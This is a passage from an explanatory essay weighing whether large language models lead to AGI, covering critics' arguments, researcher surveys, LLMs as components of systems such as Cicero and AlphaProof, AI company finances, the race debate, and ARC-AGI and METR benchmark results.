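Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that LLMs learn to imitate what people say, whereas animals learn from the consequences of their actions. He argued that an LLM in use has no goal in the outside world and doesn't learn from surprising results. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs.

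The missing ability is continual learning. AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, describes it as learning a sequence of tasks, each seen only once, while using old knowledge on new tasks without losing it. Keeping old knowledge is difficult for neural networks because they store everything in the same internal numbers, so training on a new task can overwrite what they learned from an old one.

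Developers work around this by giving models longer contexts and files of notes, and by training a new version every few months. Notes work fairly well for facts and procedures, which make up much of office work, but they are a poor substitute for practice. A surgeon who forgot every operation overnight could read yesterday's notes each morning, but their manual skill would not improve.

Hassabis and others at the laboratories agree that this gap is real, so the dispute is about whether developers can add continual learning to an LLM or have to start again. Patel replied to Sutton that imitation gives a model a starting point for learning from experience. Sutton's best counterexample is Go. DeepMind's first champion program began with records of human games, and a later program that used none was stronger. But Go is quick to simulate and easy to score, and learning medicine or law from nothing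 by trial and error would be much harder.

### Rules and unfamiliar problems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks learn patterns close to their training examples but do not reliably learn rules that hold in every case. In his classic example, a small network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it gets the last digit wrong, although a person would see at once that the rule is to copy. In his 2022 Scientific American essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, he wrote that the newest systems still suffered from the "same old problems".

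Stuart Russell, who helped draft the pause letter, gave a similar explanation in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He said that today's models are large feedforward circuits, in which data passes through once from input to output, and that such circuits must be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly. These rough representations have gaps, which is why ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs once they know the weak spots. The feedforward description holds for a single step of an LLM, but a model that writes out its reasoning reads each step back in before producing the next, so the system as a whole contains a loop.

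Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended LLMs in a debate with LeCun. As The Decoder reported, he pointed out that they solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that studies of their internal workings suggest they develop pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. Francesca Rossi, a former president of AAAI, accepts the Olympiad results, but in 2025 she told Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that models that win gold medals could still fail at arithmetic an elementary school pupil can do. Her remedy is close to the one Marcus still recommended that year, which is to combine neural networks with symbolic methods (explicit rules and logic). In one version, a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic program checks whether it makes sense.

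This proposal is quite popular. Just over 55% of participants in AAAI's survey answered its questions on reasoning, and 61.8% of those thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. But there is no standard way to measure this share. A model that writes a program, runs it and passes its proof to a checker already uses symbolic tools, and both Marcus and the laboratories could claim it as a success.

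François Chollet, a software engineer who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. A model that passes an exam after training on a million similar questions has shown skill but perhaps little intelligence. His tests therefore use coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In 2024 he thought LLMs mostly retrieved and recombined patterns they had stored. He partly changed his mind that December, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC test, and accepted that it could adapt to new tasks. In 2025 he shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. He still thinks scaling alone is insufficient, and has founded a company, Ndea, to combine deep learning with a search through possible programs. Models have since made much more progress on the later ARC tests,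 so the claim that they adapt poorly to new tasks is now the critics' least secure argument.

### The claim that LLMs delayed AGI

Chollet went further in June 2024, when he told Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He argued that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research and that excitement about LLMs had drawn talent and money away from everything else. If he is right, generative models have delayed AGI, whereas the campaigners for a pause feared the models would speed it up.

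The evidence for the first reason is good. Google published the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, in 2017, and OpenAI built on it. But OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method. Publication did not stop everywhere, though. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a reasoning model.

LeCun's career illustrates the second reason. His world-model project began inside Meta's research laboratory with Mark Zuckerberg's support. Then Meta concentrated on catching up with its competitors, and LeCun told the Financial Times that the people it hired to do so were interested only in LLMs. He calls the result a "monoculture". But after he left, he raised over a billion dollars, partly from Nvidia, whose profits come from the generative AI boom. Investors might well have offered him far less if ChatGPT had never existed. Still,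 the amount he raised is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that Fortune (2025) reported companies were spending on computing hardware.

According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, 79% of those who answered AAAI's questions on the subject said that public perceptions of AI did not match reality, 90% thought the mismatch was hindering research, and 74% of these thought hype was driving the direction of research. These answers make it plausible that hype diverted effort from other approaches, but they don't show how many years the field lost, if any. A delay of five to ten years would require some other approach to have been much closer to AGI than anyone has shown. Chollet's revised forecast also weakens his claim, because the reasoning models that made him more optimistic grew out of LLMs.

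### What researchers told AAAI

Sceptics often cite AAAI's survey as evidence that most researchers agree with them. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling existing systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune quotes the survey's phrase as "scaling up current approaches", while Live Science narrows it to scaling up LLMs. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, took the answer to mean that the industry was spending its money on a dead end. That doesn't follow, because approaches that won't produce AGI through scaling alone may still be needed to build it.

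AAAI published the survey results in March 2025. About 20% of the 475 respondents were students. Academia was the main affiliation for 67% and corporate research for 19%, and 53% of respondents were in North America. Gizmodo reported the result as 76% of all 475, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% is a percentage of the roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough to answer.

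The "current approaches" were also those of 2024 and early 2025. Live Science reported that some respondents saw the absence of GPT-5 as a sign of trouble, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that experts' answers to such surveys change substantially with the framing of the question, and that nobody has a track record in predicting AGI.

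The survey's main weakness here is that it didn't ask whether generative models could contribute to AGI. A researcher who expects LLMs to become one part of an AGI, or to write most of its code, could still answer that scaling them up is very unlikely to produce one. An older survey came closer. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) found that 57% of researchers who work on language agreed that recent research had advanced the field towards AGI in some significant way. Bove credited this figure to Stanford, whose AI Index reprinted it in April 2023. The questionnaire deliberately left AGI undefined, and the responses predate ChatGPT. The two surveys asked different people in different years, but their results are compatible, since someone can believe that LLMs are real progress towards AGI and also that they are not enough to reach it.

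### Whether the critics' target still exists

The critics formed most of these views when an LLM was mainly a text predictor. Developers now also train models on images, reward them for successful results and give them tools. The critics would not all classify such a system the same way. Marcus could count a proof checker as the symbolic half he has been asking for. Chollet already distinguishes reasoning models from the LLMs he criticised in early 2024. Reinforcement learning before release addresses only part of Sutton's objection, because the model still stops learning when people start to use it. LeCun would be the hardest to satisfy, because he rejects both reliance on text and generative training for images and video.

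Even LeCun has not always ruled out language models. In June 2026 he told an audience in Paris that building better ones could be one path to human-level AI, but "kind of a slow way". In July, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he was again explaining why he considered LLMs a dead end. The difference matters because a slow path would still lead to AGI.

The critics have a strong case that text prediction and scale alone are not enough for AGI, and few people at AI labs seem to disagree. But each of the critics' arguments identifies something missing that developers might add, so none shows that a system developed from LLMs can't become AGI. LeCun's wider claim would look right if the first AGI learned mainly by predicting the results of actions, with language added late so that it could talk to people.

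## The case that they contribute as parts, as products and as a spur to investment

Even an AGI of the kind LeCun wants would probably contain a language model. Its builders might train it on chips made for the LLM boom, with money from investors who became interested in AI because of ChatGPT. So even if no amount of improvement would turn an LLM into AGI, LLMs could still do a lot to bring AGI about. Piston engines never developed into jet engines, but the first jet airliners used airports, airlines and pilots from the piston era.

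LeCun accepts part of this. He says LLMs are becoming very good at writing code and will probably become useful in many more applications, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. If his engineers use LLMs to write code, LLMs are already helping his project as research tools.

### Language models as parts of larger systems

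By 2024, developers had connected LLMs to chemistry software written by human experts, and to a library of other AI models that users could direct in ordinary language. Baum expected more of these combinations. He thought LLMs might be relatively good at influencing people and at some paid work, while planning might need a different kind of AI. If so, LLMs might add to the risk of a takeover mainly as components of combined systems. He left open how much of such a system's ability would come from the LLM, and that share varies greatly between systems.

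In Cicero, the program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, the language model has the narrow job of turning planned moves into messages. The game's seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and their promises aren't binding. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explained in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), a planning program predicts what the other players will do, using the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's moves. The planner learned to judge positions by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. If the planned moves include taking Bulgaria, for example, the language model might write a request for help. Filters then remove messages that make no sense or would be bad strategy.

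Cicero scored more than double the human average over 40 online games. The planner also improved the messages. Experts judged that 62% of messages fitted the state of the game when the language model had only the conversation, and 87% when it also had the board and the plan.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much Cicero's messages helped it. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages and four could not. The most useful kind of message gained a player about 0.2 of a supply centre, the territories that decide the game, and the margin of error included zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Language probably matters more in games with people, who may distrust a silent neighbour. But when people played against Cicero in the study, it won nearly every game despite being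 less persuasive than they were. The language model mainly contributed by allowing a strong planner to take part in a game that people play by talking.

Generative models contributed much more to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof's network first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then trained on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. There were far too few problems in Lean for reinforcement learning, so an LLM based on Google's Gemini translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these by searching through possible steps, and learned from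 the attempts Lean had checked.

The translator did not have to be accurate, because AlphaProof can still train on a mistranslated problem. An LLM that makes too many mistakes to be trusted alone can therefore be very useful inside a system that tolerates them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry earned a silver-medal score, though they needed days of computing.

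A year later, LLMs could do this work without the other parts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in July 2025 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. Former medallists graded its answers, and a Gemini model got the same score, which was officially certified. So some combined systems may be only a stage on the direct route, needed until the LLM can do everything itself. But separate parts are still used in mathematics. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and another system, Aristotle, translated them into Lean. Most mathematicians regarded these problems as relatively easy, and some already had published solutions.

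In robotics, developers still tend to separate planning from movement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one model that plans a task and tracks progress, and another that turns its instructions into movements. In November 2026, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues described two ways of controlling a simulated household robot in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*. Their main controller started from a Google model trained on images and text, with a smaller network added to generate movements. They replaced written instructions with a learned code for each task, which let them delete all but 256 of the 257,152 entries in the model's vocabulary and left the controller unable to process text.

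On 14 tasks where this controller was weak, the team used GPT-6 Astra instead. Astra looked at the camera images, measured distances and set goals such as a new position for the gripper, while an ordinary control program calculated the joint movements 30 times a second. Astra had practised each task beforehand and kept notes, but its weights did not change. It averaged 0.639 out of 1, compared with 0.108 for the learned controller.

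The comparison favours Astra, because the team chose these tasks partly because Astra had done better on them in the team's own trials, and ran the final evaluation themselves. Astra took about 17 times longer than real time and cost tens of dollars per attempt. It also depended on good tools. When it used positions estimated from image pixels, it missed objects by centimetres, until the team gave it positions from a depth camera. In the team's experience, such changes mattered more than the wording of the prompts. But a general-purpose LLM did most of the planning, the job that Baum thought might need another kind of AI.

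Removing a component shows how much worse a system does without it, but these losses don't add up to the system's total performance. Suppose a system scores 100 with both a planner and a language model, but only 10 with either one alone. Removing either part lowers the score by 90 points, so together they appear to account for 180 points out of 100. There may therefore be no single answer to how much of an AGI is due to its LLM. It is more useful to ask how hard the LLM would be to replace. Earlier Diplomacy programs negotiated in a formal code, which was a good substitute for an LLM among programs but useless with ordinary players.

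### From sales to chips and researchers

Sales of generative AI pay for part of the work on AGI, and rising sales also lead investors to put in much more money than the products have earned.

The best figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* summarises. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and press reports, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

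| Company and period | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Company filing; annual figures normally audited | Financial Express |
| Anthropic revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Company filing; half-year figures normally unaudited | Financial Express |
| Anthropic computing and infrastructure costs, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Company filing; half-year figures normally unaudited | Financial Express |
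| Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | Company figure, normally unaudited | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Unnamed source | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | Unnamed source | PYMNTS |
| OpenAI annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report, unaudited | EconoTimes |

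The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so their figures are not closely comparable. Sales are still clearly linked to spending on computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs came to about 55 cents for every dollar it took in. OpenAI's reported figures imply that it spent nearly $21 billion in the third quarter and that sales covered less than half of that.

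In 2024, Baum described the business models of LLM companies as "tenuous" and thought that investors might refuse to pay for further growth. That now looks out of date for Anthropic, whose operating loss was only about 4% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, which arose because the company's rising value made its convertible notes and similar obligations more expensive. Baum's description still fits OpenAI, whose operating loss is larger than its revenue.

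Most of the money comes from investors. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, more than six times its total revenue since the start of 2023. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the business because of its spending commitments. That is about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic is relying on future sales to meet them.

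Those sales may not come. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat for two months and that its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections. The figure for OpenAI was also revised from about $70 billion to $50 billion, but Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, says that the revision partly reflects different accounting, so it does not mean that sales fell by $20 billion.

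### What a different kind of AI could reuse

Chips are probably the easiest thing to reuse. The chips that train LLMs are good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which nearly all neural networks need. Larchenko and colleagues trained their robot controller on Nvidia's ordinary data-centre chips. AlphaProof's main stage of reinforcement learning took about as much computing as 4,000 of Google's own processors could do in 20 days. LeCun's world models are neural networks too, so they could use the same hardware. A program made of explicit logical rules would benefit much less, although it could still use the data centres and their power supply.

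Researchers can also take their skills elsewhere. LeCun oversaw the development of Meta's Llama language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026). Palazzolo and Hornstein's *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors* describes another new company, Dream Labs, whose founder worked on Nvidia's model for humanoid robots. Anyone who has learned to keep thousands of chips working on one training run can use that experience to train a different kind of AI system.

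Investors can move money to other approaches quickly if they want to. AMI Labs was less than three months old when it raised its $1.03 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). But that sum would have paid for only about three weeks of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The LLM boom does fund other approaches, but so far they get a small share of the money. That share has to make up for any talent and funding that LLMs took from them, and Chollet bases his claim that OpenAI delayed AGI on such losses.

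Customers and training data are harder to transfer. A company that pays for a coding assistant has no particular reason to buy a robot, and records of office work contain little about how objects fall.

If investors gave up on LLMs, the chips would still exist and would probably become cheap. Internet companies benefited similarly from the fibre-optic cable left over from the dot-com crash. But investors might also stop funding other kinds of AI, and chips go out of date much faster than cable, so developers of a new approach would need to raise money within a few years to get much use out of the chips.

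### The charge that ChatGPT started a race

In March 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was spending a year at OpenAI, working on safety. He wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that friends kept asking how he could defend the company. They said OpenAI and Microsoft had baited Google into a race to build more capable AI, which would use up the little time left to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

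A company that spends another six months testing a model may lose customers, and then investors and researchers, to a competitor that doesn't. Every company therefore has a reason to test less than it would if the others agreed to wait. This commercial pressure continues. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, after falling behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, recovered with new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

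Aaronson replied that his job was to make OpenAI's products safer, for example by watermarking their text. His friends were glad about this work, but their complaint was about the effect of the company as a whole. He also said the race began with OpenAI's founding, which he put at around 2016 or 2017. If he is right, ChatGPT sped up a race that had already begun.

Defenders of OpenAI can say that somebody else would have built the same thing. This is a good argument about the technology, because before ChatGPT's release Google had published the transformer, DeepMind had trained Chinchilla, and Cicero was playing Diplomacy. Meta even released Galactica, an LLM for science, two weeks before ChatGPT, but withdrew it after three days because it made up scientific claims. The argument is weaker on timing, because after Galactica's reception other companies might have kept their models private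 for another year or more if ChatGPT had not been such a success.

Every company in a race can make the excuse that a rival would soon have released a similar product. Suppose that, without any one of five companies, another of the five would have done so within six months. Each company alone would have brought the technology forward by at most six months, but the five together might have brought it forward by ten years. The excuse may be fair to OpenAI, but it is little guide to the effect of the generative AI industry as a whole.

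Another defence is that early release gave people warning. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made AI takeover a subject for governments, and it came up at a White House press conference. They also gave safety researchers real systems to study, and Baum presents his own analysis as part of a turn towards evidence from such systems.

Early release could increase the total amount of safety research even if it left less time. Suppose it moved AGI from 2040 to 2035, so that researchers starting in 2023 had 12 years instead of 17. A hundred researchers would have done 1,700 person-years of work by 2040. If early release tripled their number, they would do 3,600 by 2035. On these invented figures, early release leads to more safety work if it raises the number of researchers to at least 142.

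But extra people can't speed up everything. Governments may need years to negotiate a treaty however many experts they employ, and nobody can observe how a system behaves over five years in less than five years. Warning also helps only if people act on it, and the leading laboratories did not stop training when the open letter's signatories asked them to.

### What would have happened otherwise

Both sides compare real events with an imagined alternative history, and they often imagine different ones. The comparisons below are rough judgements, but they show how much the choice of alternative matters.

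| Take away | What might have happened instead | What generative AI did, on this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Only the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 | Another company releases a similar chatbot within a year or two | Brought AGI slightly closer |
| All sales of generative AI | Laboratories continue with much smaller budgets | Possibly brought AGI much closer, by paying for chips and staff |
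| Language models that work well | Researchers try other designs, with less money | Brought AGI closer, or delayed it if a better design was within reach |

Even when people agree on what would have happened without a cause, they can disagree about how much credit or blame it deserves. Aaronson thinks Donald Trump might not have won the 2016 American presidential election without Facebook's recommendation algorithm, but that most people wouldn't call the algorithm the most important reason for his rise. Similarly, LLMs could move the arrival of AGI from 2045 to 2035 while contributing few of the ideas behind it.

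The effect of releasing these models on safety depends mostly on what companies would have done with them otherwise. If companies would have kept improving them nearly as fast in private, early release warned the public and left safety researchers with almost as much time. If companies would have kept them as modest research projects, release took away years in which safety researchers could have worked. For a delay of a few months, rapid private progress seems more likely, since several companies already had capable models. Over ten years, modest research projects become more plausible, because it is hard to see who would have paid for today's data centres without products to sell.

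## What current models can do and still cannot

Most test scores can't show whether generative models are becoming AGI, because people who think they are and people who think they aren't would have predicted the same scores. Both sides expect a model that has read thousands of law exams to pass another one. The useful results are the ones they disagreed about in advance. People who think LLMs won't lead to AGI expected them to fail at problems unlike their training data and to lose track of what they were doing on long tasks. People who expect LLMs to become AGI predicted steady progress on both.

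### Unfamiliar puzzles

The best-known tests of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems are Chollet's coloured-grid ARC puzzles, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the first set, ARC-AGI-1 of 2019, resists memorization. Every puzzle has a different rule, so stored answers don't help, and each gives only a handful of examples, too few for statistical pattern-matching. The rules rely only on ideas nearly everyone has, such as objects and symmetry, and official scores come from puzzles the foundation keeps private.

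*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score in the foundation's 2024 contest was 55.5%, well short of the 85% target. Scores on such puzzles should keep rising if LLMs are becoming generally intelligent, but more training should hardly help if they only store and recombine patterns.

The scores did rise, but not through size alone. In March 2026, models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Models that write out their reasoning did far better, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

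In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. That May, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that o3 scored 53.0% on the old test and 3.0% on the new one, where the foundation treats anything below 5% as noise. The sceptics' apparent win didn't last. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%, and by the following spring the foundation was citing progress on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that the latest models "excel at reasoning".

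These scores may overstate the models' abilities, though. Developers can make synthetic training data for ARC too, by having a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles. After that much practice, the private puzzles are more familiar. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers and no mention of ARC, correctly named the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. Practice can help even a small model a lot. The 24% contest winner had only 4 billion parameters, but it had trained on synthetic puzzles and also adjusted its parameters during the test.

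The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with a new format based on simple video games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most five keys, an undo button and a pointer, and must experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

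The score for each level depends on the number of moves:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{moves a typical successful player needs}}{\text{moves the AI needs}}\right)^2$$

An AI scores 25% if it needs twice as many moves as a person and 4% if it needs five times as many. The foundation stops the run beyond that point. It says humans can solve every game, meaning at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it.

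Before the launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that success would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. The foundation also expected that AI would still need more moves than people, even after it learned to win.

| Date (2026) | Model | Conditions | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test at launch | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
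| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official score | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, but ARC-AGI-3 lasted little more than five months. ARC Prize acknowledges in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the prediction about moves also failed. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The people who made this prediction had designed the test and knew the models well, so its failure tells us more than an outsider's wrong guess would.

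However, Astra was efficient only in the number of moves it made. The scoring doesn't count how much an AI thinks between moves, and Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Astra's performance also counts against LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot predict the results of their actions. Astra kept notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, a third to predict the patrols and a fourth to check the predictions against what happened. This is a world model in LeCun's sense, although it describes a small game with fixed rules rather than a real setting such as a kitchen.

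### One model, two scores

Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games using two different harnesses, and ARC Prize published both scores on the same day. In the Standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

The choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. TNW also corrected its launch story, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

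TNW's headline overstates the software's role. According to ARC Prize, the adapter does not supply strategies for the games and only gives the model back its own earlier thoughts. A person who forgot everything after each move except a few written notes would also play badly, and giving them an ordinary memory would not be solving the puzzle for them. But the 62.7% does show that Astra is not good enough at deciding what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

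A harness that people build for particular games can raise a model's score on some games without helping on others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game it scored 0% both ways. The harness's designers had supplied much of the strategy, and it didn't carry over. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with the official 30.16%. Such claims are hard to assess without knowing how the harness does on games its designers have never seen. The foundation has built a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

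Live Science reported warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimization. That description fits the adapter poorly, though it may be true of some of Astra's other scores. In July, before Astra was public, OpenAI had already tested Sol while keeping its reasoning and condensing the record. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

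Harnesses have mattered for years. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024, the best external harnesses raised success on a set of programming problems by almost 40% compared with the best model using a minimal harness. For the direct route, it matters little how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the harness, because an AGI made of an LLM and some general-purpose memory software would still be an extended generative model. The model's score without the harness matters only for the claim that the model alone would be enough.

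### How METR measures task length

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors implies that LLMs will stay unreliable on long tasks until someone redesigns them. Believers in the direct route expect models to manage longer and longer tasks as training and tools improve. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, tracks how long a task models can manage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

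METR first times people with the relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^b}$$

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. According to METR's summary of the study (2025), length is a useful measure of difficulty because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step.

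| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, and the last from its May 2026 update. Between the two, METR corrected its method, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, the horizon grew roughly 70 to 90 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar improvement in its own tests. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 over 40%.

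Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called METR's time horizon measure the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But the values depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on LessWrong, notes that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. Its horizon rose by more than an hour when METR changed the tasks.

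The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to an hour look less impressive, but the later rise from one hour to more than five, which took about nine months, was almost entirely in the harder range.

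METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because it had too few tasks that long. For example, if a model solves five out of ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, and there is no other evidence, the model's horizon could be anywhere from under 3 hours to nearly 100 hours.

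METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR only estimated how long people would need for the longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but uncertainty about the human times now adds to the uncertainty about the models.

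### Success half the time

Few employers would accept a worker who failed at half of their tasks. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon on the older tasks was 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. Its gain over o3 was also smaller at 80% success, where the horizon rose by a quarter from o3's 20 minutes, than at 50%, where it rose by about half.

These two numbers allow a rough check of LeCun's formula. If GPT-5 had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 9% chance of success on an eight-hour task. METR's curve gives 25 minutes and about 26%. So GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than a constant error rate would predict, and probably more successful on long ones. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 can't do some short tasks, but it can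 complete some long ones because it can handle the steps or correct its mistakes. Task length alone therefore doesn't explain its failures, though a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern even if errors within each task accumulated as LeCun says.

The same curve gives GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute for work that has to succeed 99 times in 100. The exact figure is doubtful, because Fithian's results show that the curve fits badly for short tasks. But it does show that a model with an impressive 50% horizon can still be far from the reliability that surgery or driving needs.

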